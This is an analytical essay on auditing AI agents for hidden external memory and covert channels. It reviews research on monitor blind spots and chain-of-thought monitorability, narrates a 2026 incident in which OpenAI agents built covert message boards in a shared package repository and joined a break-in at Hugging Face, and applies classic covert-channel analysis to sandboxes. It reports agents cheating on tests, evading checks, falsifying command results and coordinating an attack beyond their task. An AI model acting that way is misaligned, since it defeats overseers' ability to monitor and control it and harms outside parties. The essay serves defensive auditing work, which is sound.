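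So every change the agent makes results from one of its outputs, but that output doesn't have to contain the change. A one-line command can rename forty files or forty thousand without listing them.

### What the logs leave out

A monitor that reads the model's inputs needs them exactly as the model received them. Suppose the monitor reads a log that keeps only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result. If a tool returns a list of 400 invoices with 40 characters per name, the model receives all 16,000 characters, but the log keeps only the first 50 names. If the harness had cut the list to 2,000 characters before passing it to the model, the model and the monitor would have had the same 50 names.

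A monitor can also miss information stored in images. When the agent reopens its spending chart, the model receives the image, but the log may contain only a file name and a size. The LessWrong post assumes that only plain text passes between calls, which is not true for an agent that can read images.

Whoever runs the harness can mostly fix these engineering problems, because the harness assembles every context and could save a full copy. The copies take up storage, and some will contain customers' data. An outside monitor may not have this option, since it cannot read the item that Codex encrypts.

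The records also have to be genuine. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that monitoring an adversarial agent helps only if the agent cannot subvert the monitoring tools. He recommends treating transcripts as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure. Saving the model's inputs and outputs outside the sandbox would make them harder to alter. The saved copy would include the commands the model sent, but not necessarily everything the sandbox did in response.

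### Sessions reviewed one at a time

Even a complete set of records may not help if nobody reads them together. If an agent tidies invoices on Monday and ignores a folder on Tuesday, reviewers who each see only one session might not notice a connection. Reviewing agents separately can cause the same problem. *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, 2026) found that as more agents coordinated an attack on a simulated AI lab, monitors that reviewed each agent separately became less likely to catch any of them.

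A monitor can keep old records and read them alongside new ones, and the workload need not be prohibitive. Comparing every pair among 200 sessions would take 19,900 comparisons, but the monitor only has to compare sessions that touched the same file or folder. To find them, it needs a record of which sessions wrote and read each item. The workload can still be heavy. Investigators of the 2026 package-repository case had about 1,300 transcripts, each from a single agent's run, plus a separate collection of messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

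Timing is a harder problem. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI added real-time monitoring to its evaluations after an incident in which its test agents acted against real people. A real-time monitor can stop a dangerous command before it does damage. But on Monday it has to check the sorting of the invoices before any session has relied on the folders, and nothing about the folders looks dangerous. It could detect the connection on Tuesday at the earliest, and only if it still has Monday's record.

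If a monitor has exact copies of the model's inputs and outputs, the data that programs used and the records of earlier sessions, then any memory that affected the agent is somewhere in those copies, though the monitor may not recognise it.

### Records that the monitor cannot interpret

The LessWrong thread discusses the possibility that an AI would write its plans in coded language, and one reply is that a checker running the same model could tell that the code existed. Another comment gives the example of a drug formula only a few tokens long. A weaker model could read every token and have no idea what the drug would do to people years later.

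The answer about identical models has some merit. If the name B leads the model to leave a folder alone, a copy of the model with the same context should tend to do so too. Without knowing what B means, the monitor can change the name in the copy's context and see whether the copy acts differently. This would show that the name matters but not why, and it can take many reruns. A context with 400 file names needs 400 reruns to test each name once, and 79,800 to test every pair. Asking the copy for an explanation takes fewer runs, but the copy may be responding to a cue it cannot describe, or may be no more candid than the original.

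Monitors also miss cheating that is visible in the information they are given. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, gives figures for two cheats by OpenAI's coding agents that spread to nearly all the training tasks. In one, the agent's program exited before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an exception that made the testing software skip them. The researchers used GPT-4o as the monitor, with and without access to the agent's chain of thought. The table shows the share of cheating it caught in each case.

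| Cheat | Tool calls and final outputs only | Chain of thought as well |
|---|---|---|
| Exiting early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both cheats combined | 60% | 95% |

Both cheats were simple enough that the researchers could find them afterwards with a text search, which they used as the standard for these scores. The search worked because the researchers knew what to look for. The monitor that read only the agent's actions had the same evidence but missed 60% of the early exits. Although GPT-4o was a weaker model than the agent, it caught nearly everything once it could read the agent's reasoning. A monitor can therefore be less capable than the agent if the agent explains itself in plain language.

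Agents may be explaining themselves less than they used to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, gives details. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching.

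If the invoice agent writes down less of its reasoning, Monday's record might never explain what B stands for. Joining the records of the two sessions would then not help a monitor understand the folders.

AISI also tested a monitor that saw an agent's actions but not its reasoning while the agent tried to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网科技, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

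None of this measured stored memory directly, but it shows that a monitor can read an agent's actions and miss what they add up to. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. External memory might make monitoring less useful against misbehaviour that takes long reasoning, since an agent that saves its intermediate results needs less reasoning in any one session. Research at OpenAI agrees with AISI's on the overall trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) forecast that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more intelligent, though the two measures behind this forecast are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

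How well a monitor detects hidden messages depends on what it can access, and images show this most clearly. For *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang planted messages in ordinary-looking images and tested seven detectors with four levels of access. They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random image with a message than to a random image without one. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector earns 1. Detectors that had only the image's pixels reached 0.61, while detectors that also had a reference to compare the image with reached 1.00. The researchers conclude that any claim about the safety of such agents should specify what the monitor can access.

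They planted these messages, so the result does not show whether agents would plant them unprompted. A monitor may also have no reference to compare against. The invoice agent drew its own spending chart, so no earlier, clean version exists. An auditor could make one by redrawing the chart from the spending data, which would also show whether the tall bar belongs there. For the folders, the closest thing to a reference is a copy of the invoices as they were before Monday's session.

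## The 2026 case: notes left in a shared package repository

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI passed information through directory names, as the invoice agent might, but on a far larger scale. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone. Some left notes in a service they all used to install software, others found them, and the service gradually became a message board. In July, about 700 of the agents using it took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

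On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post about the incident. The same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, and checking OpenAI's report was outside its scope. OpenAI is therefore almost the only source for May, June and anything that happened during training.

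### From a stray file to a message board

The service was Artifactory, a package repository made by the software company JFrog, and OpenAI ran its own copy. A package repository stores software packages and fetches new ones on request, so a sandbox can install what it needs without connecting to the public internet.

In its technical report, OpenAI begins its account on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that needed internet files it could not reach. While looking for a way around the block, the agent happened to write a file to Artifactory. A table of events in the same report puts the first such file earlier, on 20 April. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent read either file again, so neither is known to have served as external memory.

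On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In its chain of thought, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent considered the possibility of communicating by note and added "but likely no".

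From 13 May, other agents found such notes and began to write their own. OpenAI dates the first confirmed two-way exchange on a second copy of Artifactory to 17 June. By early July the agents were sending so much traffic that the service failed. After finding that agents had gained control of the service, OpenAI took it offline and brought up a fresh copy on 6 July, without the old notes. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the agents as restoring the board after engineers shut it down. OpenAI calls the erasure of the notes a side effect of the rebuild, so Nextgov's description makes it sound more deliberate than it was.

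OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a program and return a hidden piece of text as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible.

According to METR, an agent with one of the apparently impossible tasks noticed on 8 July that it could create directories in Artifactory's cache, where the service keeps copies of files for reuse. It made several as tests. About seven hours later, after concluding that its task had no intended solution, it asked other agents for ideas in the name of a new directory. METR dates this message to about 23:00 UTC. OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt service to 16:01, so it may be counting one of the tests. A smaller message board had also started in another part of Artifactory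 that afternoon.

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of these agents had run into trouble. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Rebuilding Artifactory removed the notes but not anything the model had learned while they were there. The agents that started again on 8 July ran mainly on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board was active. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious. If so, the same behaviour may return even if an operator wipes the shared store between runs.

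The second board outlasted many of the agents that wrote on it. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the cache and used it in their own run. During its cleanup the next day, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

### Why ordinary permissions were enough

Each agent's commands ran in a separate container, and OpenAI's controls governed what each container could reach on the network. But all the containers could reach Artifactory, which would keep what an agent wrote there. Another agent could then read it without any leak from the containers themselves.

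In May, agents built the first board with a login that OpenAI had given all of them for installing packages. OpenAI confirms that they used this login and did not exploit a vulnerability. After the outage, OpenAI removed the login from new workloads, but this did not prevent the second board because creating the directories required no login. According to METR, the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough. As METR understands it, Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to isolate its users from one another or to stop them communicating.

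Agents could also detect one another before any of them wrote a message. Installing a package leaves traces in the cache, and agents noticed the traces of others running in parallel. One noted in its reasoning that these paths were important. The first information to pass between the July agents was thus a by-product of normal work, like the trail in the grid experiment.

Neither a shared login nor anonymous access shows who wrote a note. METR had to identify each writer by searching the agents' transcripts for the command that created the message. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

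An engineer writing at iximiuz Labs concludes from the case that agents can now exploit something as harmless as permission to create a directory with any name. A company listing the dangerous permissions in its sandboxes would probably have left that one out.

### Notes to self and messages to others

OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note or file in an outside system, "usually as a form of external memory". Other agents noticed it, inferred that they were not alone and started using the same system to collaborate. In its technical report, OpenAI says a little more cautiously that agents often wrote the first notes as external memory or to test a system.

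This finding comes from OpenAI's later review of the agents' reasoning during training, and the company gives no count of each kind of note. The examples it describes in detail don't fit the pattern very well. The file of 8 May was an accident, the note of 12 May was a request to other agents, and the July board grew out of some tests and a plea for help. Even the made-up example that OpenAI offers as typical is a message to others. It is a web address that contains the answer to one test question and a request for the answer to another. A note to oneself is a plausible starting point for a message board, but the public evidence for it is mostly OpenAI's summary.

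METR has better evidence that individual agents used the July board as memory. Containers sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state, which rolled back the agent's own memory but not the messages on the board. Some agents seem to have backed up their notes there for this reason.

One agent's reasoning mentions messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. METR found this case while tracing a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them. This agent had written two of the messages during a period that a reset later erased from both its memory and METR's transcript. The messages remained on the board, but neither the agent nor METR still had a record of the agent writing them. A monitor with only the transcript could not have known what the agent was reading about its own past. METR reports the case in a footnote and does not say whether the messages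 changed what the agent did next, so the case falls just short of a full demonstration of external memory.

In other cases, two agents do one job. The agent that started the main board was running low on its budget when a second agent arrived with the same task, so it posted a file of notes for its successor. The successor read in the notes that the first agent had already inspected some source code, and decided not to inspect it again. This closely resembles the invoice agent's second morning, except that the notes are memory only if the two agents count as one worker.

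Some posts came from programs that agents had left running. METR traced one message to a script that an agent had started many hours earlier. The transcript contains the command that started the script but not the message, which the script sent on its own when a certain event occurred.

Agents also picked up ways of organising the board from the traces others left on it. By 10 July its top level had too many entries to list easily. One agent created a directory as its inbox and asked others to leave replies there. Some hours later, another agent looked at such an inbox and copied the idea. Nobody had assigned this work, and an earlier agent had tried the same thing but received no messages. Agents eventually left more than 19,000 messages in inboxes like these. In Heylighen's terms this is stigmergy, though the agents also explained their conventions to one another in words.

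### Rates during training

OpenAI re-examined one of the training runs that contributed to the internal research model, using chain-of-thought monitors to measure how often agents communicated without authorisation. It reports that the overall rate stayed fairly flat during the run, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. It plots the serious cases on an enlarged scale, which suggests they remained a small share of the total.

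The agents did not send improvised messages much more often, but what they communicated mattered more. To see this trend, an auditor would have had to read the messages, or the reasoning behind them, rather than only count them.

OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from training in which agents work together through an official collaboration tool and earn rewards by exchanging information. When the tool was missing, agents in rare cases found a substitute, and training sometimes reinforced this too. The explanation is reasonable, but OpenAI does not describe an experiment that tests it, such as training a similar model without the tool. The measurements also cover a single run and depend on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

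### What OpenAI's staff and monitors saw

After OpenAI's first detailed presentation in early August, The Star's *OpenAI models joined forces months ahead of Hugging Face hack* (2026) described the message boards as undetected, but the later report shows that several people had come across them.

| Date | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | The board stayed in use |
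| 27 June | Responders traced a network alert to an evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the outage, responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations two days later |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

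Some staff had therefore understood what the first board was. But OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or grasp its significance, so they treated the problem as a compromised server. The 27 June alert was about network activity, not the notes, and responders found the board only because they investigated further.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signals. The company largely accepts this. Its technical report says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and its shorter post says they should have. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) suggests how little the company knew. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

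OpenAI says it had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations in which the July board appeared. The agents' reasoning in those evaluations was recorded, and an automated monitor reading it might have noticed the board. OpenAI does not say whether its monitors covered the May and June training runs, in which the first board appeared.

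OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents' reasoning was often explicit. One described the cache as "a covert mailbox among agents". However, OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so a test on the same incident is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch something new.

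An alert a day before the breach could have come more than a day after the main board began. The board started at about 23:00 on 8 July, and agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. An alert 29 hours after the first message would still have come more than a day before the breach, but by then the board would have held well over a thousand messages. The claim is about preventing the break-in, and OpenAI does not say how soon a monitor would have noticed the first note. It has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to evaluations of this kind.

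### What investigators could read

Most of the notes were legible. The agents wrote in a compressed English full of capitals, abbreviations and task numbers, but they asked questions, offered help and announced results in recognisable words. Some named the agents they were addressing. METR identified 5,855 files on the main board and decoded 4,489. Most of those were ordinary compressed archives, and only 28 were in a format used for encryption. The others were mostly incomplete or damaged. The signatures agents added on 13 July showed who had sent a message without concealing what it said.

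The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid detection by people. The case is therefore mainly evidence about memory that nobody was looking at, and much weaker evidence of whether agents can store information in a form that a monitor would read but not understand.

Legible messages could still be hard to follow. METR's investigators often needed a lot of context to interpret a message that other agents seemed to understand at once. The investigators suggest that the agents already had this context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. For a time, METR thought the word "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, when it was part of an agent's name.

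The investigators could read most of the text in the messages, but they needed transcripts to learn what the messages led to. At first they had about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, and could identify the authors of only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later provided a fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300. From a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact command that wrote them and another six to a probable author. With these links, METR could finally follow the larger projects on the board and see which agents had acted on which messages.

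METR estimates that even the fuller set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The rest is missing because container resets wiped some periods and some transcripts end early. Agents also communicated elsewhere in Artifactory and through outside services. METR found falsified command results in parts of about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests, but OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see.

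There was too much material for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR says these analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. It saw no sign that they lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. The counts of messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of what agents intended, because most of the counts came from simple text patterns, while most of the accounts relied on a language model's judgement.

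### Misaligned agents or poor isolation

OpenAI presents the incident largely as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents pursued aims their developers did not intend. It identifies four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* takes a similar view, calling the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at a task in unintended ways.

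METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. Some agents refused to take part, but this was rare.

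Other commentators regard the case as a fairly ordinary security failure. Lawfare criticises OpenAI for presenting it as neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* quotes a TechCrunch article by Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai that says OpenAI failed to configure its sandbox properly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for the kind of failure one should expect in a complex and tightly connected system. OpenAI replies that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

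That reply applies to the break-in but not to the notes, which the agents could leave with ordinary permissions. Neither board could have formed there if each agent had had its own copy of the service, or if agents had been unable to write anything that others could read.

Alignment explains more about what the agents did with the board, because most users of a shared package repository do not use it to organise an attack. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. However, this test measured attacks, not whether agents left notes.

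Leaving a note is harder to call misaligned in itself, since OpenAI says communication between agents is not inherently a problem. Forlini points out that the company has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR reports that the agents were instructed to use only the intended weakness and told that any other approach would fail. Readers outside OpenAI cannot check whether the prompt also prohibited the agents from contacting one another.

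For an auditor concerned with external memory, poor isolation is the more useful explanation. Better-aligned agents might all have refused to attack Hugging Face but still saved notes in Artifactory so that the notes would survive a container reset. Those notes would have been harmless, but the monitors would have missed them too.

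## Covert storage channels and how to find them in a sandbox

OpenAI's agents passed information to one another by doing things they had permission to do. Computer scientists have worried about programs like this since shared mainframes. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on confidential data. The customer can't deny the service access to the data because it needs the data to do its job. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing that data to the service's owner. A customer can see wrong answers from a service that works badly, but usually sees no sign of a leak.

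Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with a service that has memory, which can collect data and return it when its owner next calls. Lampson also lists a permanent file in the owner's directory, a temporary file that the owner reads before it disappears, and the service's bill, whose exact amount could encode information.

Lampson concluded that a confined program must be memoryless, which means it keeps nothing within itself between calls. A language model with fixed weights meets that condition, but the invoice agent can still use what it learned on Monday because its files remain in the sandbox. Lampson also considered storage outside the program, and thought the main difficulty there was identifying every kind of storage a system provides.

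### Why access rules were not enough

The problem became urgent with multilevel secure systems, which hold data at several classification levels on one computer and must prevent information flow from higher levels to lower ones. The standard access rules, the Bell–LaPadula model, forbid a program from reading anything above its own level or writing anything below it.

Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recalls proving that an experimental kernel (the core of an operating system) satisfied this model. He then learned from its designer that a high-level program could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota. The low-level program asks for disk space and learns one bit of information from whether the request succeeds, without either program opening a file it shouldn't.

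The US Department of Defense made the search for such paths part of its criteria for evaluating secure computers, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book. Gligor (1993) explains in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* that developers had to search for storage channels from class B2 upwards and for timing channels from B3, and had to use formal methods at A1, the highest class.

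The usual sender in these analyses is a Trojan horse, a program that a malicious user has slipped into the system. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes the channel itself as typically a side effect of trusted software that is functioning properly, so it doesn't require a bug.

### Kinds of channel

- An overt channel exists for communication. A notes file that an agent keeps for its next session is one.
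- A covert channel carries information although the system's designers did not intend it for communication, as the disk quota does.
- A storage channel is a covert channel in which one party changes stored state and another later detects the change. In Gligor's example, UNIX refuses to delete a directory that has anything in it. A high-level program can put a file there or leave it empty, and a low-level user who tries to delete the directory learns which.
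- A timing channel is a covert channel in which the timing of events carries the information. He and Gligor (1992), in *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code*, describe a sender that moves a disk's read head to one of two positions, so that the receiver's next request takes a longer or shorter time.
- A side channel reveals information that nobody chose to send. For instance, the time a program takes to reject a password may show how much of the guess was right.

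The meaning of "covert" has changed since Lampson, who used it for paths such as a service's effect on system load and put storage in a separate category. The distinction between storage and timing channels isn't sharp, and Gligor keeps it only because the Orange Book does. For example, a package might install in two seconds rather than forty because a copy from the day before is still in the cache. That copy is stored state, but the agent could detect it by timing the installation.

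If everything stops overnight, including any program the agent started, a timing effect from Monday can reach Tuesday's session only through stored state. A burst of processor load on Monday, for example, will be over by then. An auditor looking for memory that lasts overnight can therefore concentrate on storage.

The sorted invoice folders don't fit neatly into any of these categories. The file system exists to store names, and the company wants its invoices sorted, but nobody set up the folders to tell the next session which suppliers to skip. A temporary file from a crashed script is closer to a side channel, because the first session didn't mean to send anything.

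### Kemmerer's conditions

In 1983 Richard Kemmerer set out minimum conditions for a storage channel. The table applies them to Millen's disk quota and to the invoice agent, where the same model is both sender and receiver, at different times.

| Condition | Disk quota | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties can reach the same attribute of a shared resource | The amount of free space | The folder that each invoice is in |
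| The sender can change it | The high-level program fills the quota | Monday's script moves the files |
| The receiver can detect the change | The low-level program's request fails | Tuesday's listing shows the new locations |
| Something starts the two parties and puts the events in order | The programs take turns | Monday's session ends before Tuesday's begins |

The last condition is often awkward to meet when two programs run at the same time. One of Lampson's examples uses the locks that stop one program from writing a file while another is reading it. To send a stream of bits this way, the programs need three files: one for the data and two to signal when each bit is ready and when the receiver has taken it. The invoice agent doesn't need these signals, because its sessions run in date order and Tuesday's session can read everything at once.

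Other practical obstacles are smaller for the invoice agent. Millen says covert channels are difficult to exploit because a Trojan horse has to find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly to a partner program running at the same time, without being detected. The agent already has the data and can leave it unencoded somewhere the monitor doesn't check.

Kemmerer gave similar conditions for timing channels, including that the sender and receiver have access to the same resource. He and Gligor found these conditions too strict, because a sender can delay programs ahead of the receiver in a queue and make the receiver start late without sharing anything with it directly. Stored information can also pass through intermediate steps, so an auditor has to look beyond the places that both sessions can reach.

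Meeting the conditions shows only that a channel could exist, not that the agent has used it as memory.

### Where the analogy fails

In a multilevel system, analysts look for information flows that violate the order of the security levels. Files in an ordinary sandbox have no such levels, and the invoice agent's sessions have the same access on Monday and Tuesday. No flow from Monday's session to Tuesday's would break the multilevel rules, so an analyst using the textbook method would find no covert channels.

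Kemmerer's own procedure would set these cases aside. As Gligor describes it, the analyst gives each candidate one of four labels:

- L, if a legal channel already connects the two processes
- N, if nobody can gain useful information from it
- S, if the sender and the receiver are the same process
- P, if it is a potential covert channel

The invoice folders would get an L, because the agent has permission to both write and read them. They would also get an S if the two sessions count as a single process. An auditor looking for hidden memory has to keep these entries.

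On systems where users decide who can open their files, a Trojan horse can leak data through ordinary files, so Gligor sees no point in asking how it might do so covertly. Similarly, an agent that can write a notes file has no need to signal through the disk quota. It makes sense to check the obvious stores first and look for less obvious ones once the monitor covers those.

The policy has to be defined by what the monitor covers instead of by security levels. For example, it might allow Monday's session to influence Tuesday's only through state that the monitor records. Any path through unrecorded state then counts as a channel, regardless of the agent's permissions.

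The harm is also different. The classic risk is that a secret leaks, while the risk with agents is that information the monitor hasn't seen will influence what they do. Gligor describes a closer case, in systems that protect the integrity of data rather than its secrecy. A user with little authority uses a covert channel to make an accounts payable program print cheques that it shouldn't.

### Noninterference

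Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a precise definition of the absence of channels in 1982. As Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, puts it, one party is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other later sees. Let w be a sequence of inputs to a computer, ending with one from user Y, and let Y(w) be the output that Y gets back. Let w/X be the same sequence with all of user X's inputs deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if, for every such sequence,

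Y(w) = Y(w/X)

Applied directly to the invoice agent, this would forbid memory altogether, because Tuesday's session would have to behave as though Monday's had never happened.

Rushby's report extends the definition to policies that allow information to pass only through a named intermediary. One of his examples is a network encryption device. Messages from the secret side may reach the network only through the encryption unit or through a bypass for their headers, which must stay readable. For the invoice agent, the monitor's records can serve as the intermediary.

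To write this down, divide the environment that Monday's session leaves behind into two parts. Let s be the part that the monitor's records include by the time the agent acts on it, and u the rest. Let B be the agent's behaviour on Tuesday. The condition is that

P(B | s, u) = P(B | s, u′)

for any two versions u and u′ that Monday's session could have left alongside the same s. In words, what the monitor does not see should make no difference to what the agent does later.

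The condition compares probabilities because a language model can act differently in two identical runs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar condition in *PACE* for agents that handle secrets. If two contexts differ only in the secret, the distributions of what the agent sends out should differ by at most a small amount δ. They use this condition as a standard for comparison and do not claim that their own system meets it.

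Suppose the folder names are the only uncovered state. An auditor reruns Tuesday's session 100 times with the names as they were after Monday's session, and 100 times with the suppliers shuffled between the folders. If the agent skips a certain supplier in 90 of the first 100 runs and 10 of the second 100, the condition clearly fails.

Finding no difference would prove much less. If the original names caused the agent to skip the supplier in only 1% of runs, and the shuffled ones never did, there would still be about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no skips in all 100 runs with the original names. The auditor would also have tried only one alternative arrangement. Li and colleagues say that a finite number of observations cannot by itself establish their condition.

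If the monitor has the folder listing but can't interpret it, the names belong to s, and the condition can hold even though the memory remains hidden.

### A resource matrix for the invoice sandbox

Kemmerer's shared resource matrix helps find candidate channels but doesn't prove that they exist. It is a table of stored attributes and the operations that can reach them, with an R where an operation reads an attribute and an M where it modifies one. If one party can modify an attribute that another can read, the two may have a channel.

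Suppose the invoice agent has tools for writing a file, reading a text file, listing a folder with its dates, viewing an image and installing a package. On Monday it also wrote three scripts that run in its Python interpreter:

- *Load* reads the invoices and builds a table of suppliers in the interpreter's variables.
- *Sort* uses that table to move the invoices into folders A and B.
- *Draw* uses the table to replace the spending chart.

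In the matrix, a capital R or M marks something an operation does directly. A small r marks an indirect read, explained below. The entries cover only successful calls.

| Resource | Write file | Read file | List folder | View image | Install package | Load | Sort | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File content | M | R | r | r | | R | r | r |
| File and folder names | M | | R | | | | M | |
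| Timestamps | M | | R | | | | M | M |
| Chart | | | | R | | | | M |
| Package cache | | | | | R, M | | | |
| Interpreter variables | | | r | r | | M | R | R |

Every row has an M and a capital R, so every row is a candidate. But suppose the monitor saves the text of every file the agent reads with its tool, and the operator restarts the interpreter each night. An auditor who looked only at the capital letters might then cross off two rows, because the monitor would record any invoice the agent reopened with the tool on Tuesday, and Monday's variables would be gone by then.

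The small letters come from the transitive step, which looks for operations that carry information from one resource to another. If some operation changes x on the basis of y, then anything that reads x also indirectly reads y. The loading script carries information from the invoices into the variables, and the sorting script carries it from the variables into the folder names:

invoice content → interpreter variables → folder names → Tuesday's listing

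Listing the folder on Tuesday can reveal what Monday's session found in the invoices, even though the operator has wiped the interpreter and the agent has not reopened them. The sorting script had already copied the result elsewhere before the interpreter was restarted. "List folder" therefore gets a lowercase r for the variables and another for the file content. The drawing script can also pass information on through the chart.

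The matrix leaves out one important carrier, the model itself. "Write file" has no R because the text comes from the model's context, but anything the agent has read in a session may influence what it writes. If the auditor adds a row for the context, the transitive step connects every resource the agent can read to every resource it can change, and small letters fill most of the table. A general command line has the same effect, since a column for "run any command" would have an R and an M in almost every row.

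The method is better at tracing particular scripts than at describing a whole agent. An auditor can still use it to decide which reads to record. In this example, the monitor needs folder listings, the images the agent views and package installation messages, as well as the text of files.

Some candidates won't work in practice. If a backup program resets every file's date overnight, the row for timestamps keeps its letters, but the agent can't use the dates in Tuesday's session to learn about Monday's. The package cache may be more useful, because an installer often reports that it is using a cached copy, and the agent could infer that somebody installed the package before. A candidate counts as a real channel only if the auditor can describe a sequence of events in which it carries information.

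A matrix can also omit relevant operations. For example, trying to open a missing file produces an error, so even "Read file" reveals whether a name exists. Gligor reports a comparison of two matrices for three internal variables of Xenix, a version of UNIX. One came from the reference manuals and the other from an automated analysis of the source code of a secure version. The matrix based on the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. A matrix based on the short tool descriptions that developers write for agents is unlikely to be more complete.

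### False channels in source code

Information-flow analysis derives the entries from the source code, so it depends less on what the manuals mention. The statement `a := b` carries information from b to a. The statement `if v = k then a := b else a := c` also carries information from v to a, because the value of a may reveal whether v equals k. A tool collects these flows and tries to prove that each one respects the security levels. A person then examines the flows for which the proof failed.

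Most of the possible covert channels that analysis tools flag are false alarms. According to Gligor, an analysis of the secure operating system SCOMP left 68 formulas unproven, of which only 14 corresponded to covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about 20 lines, and all but one were false.

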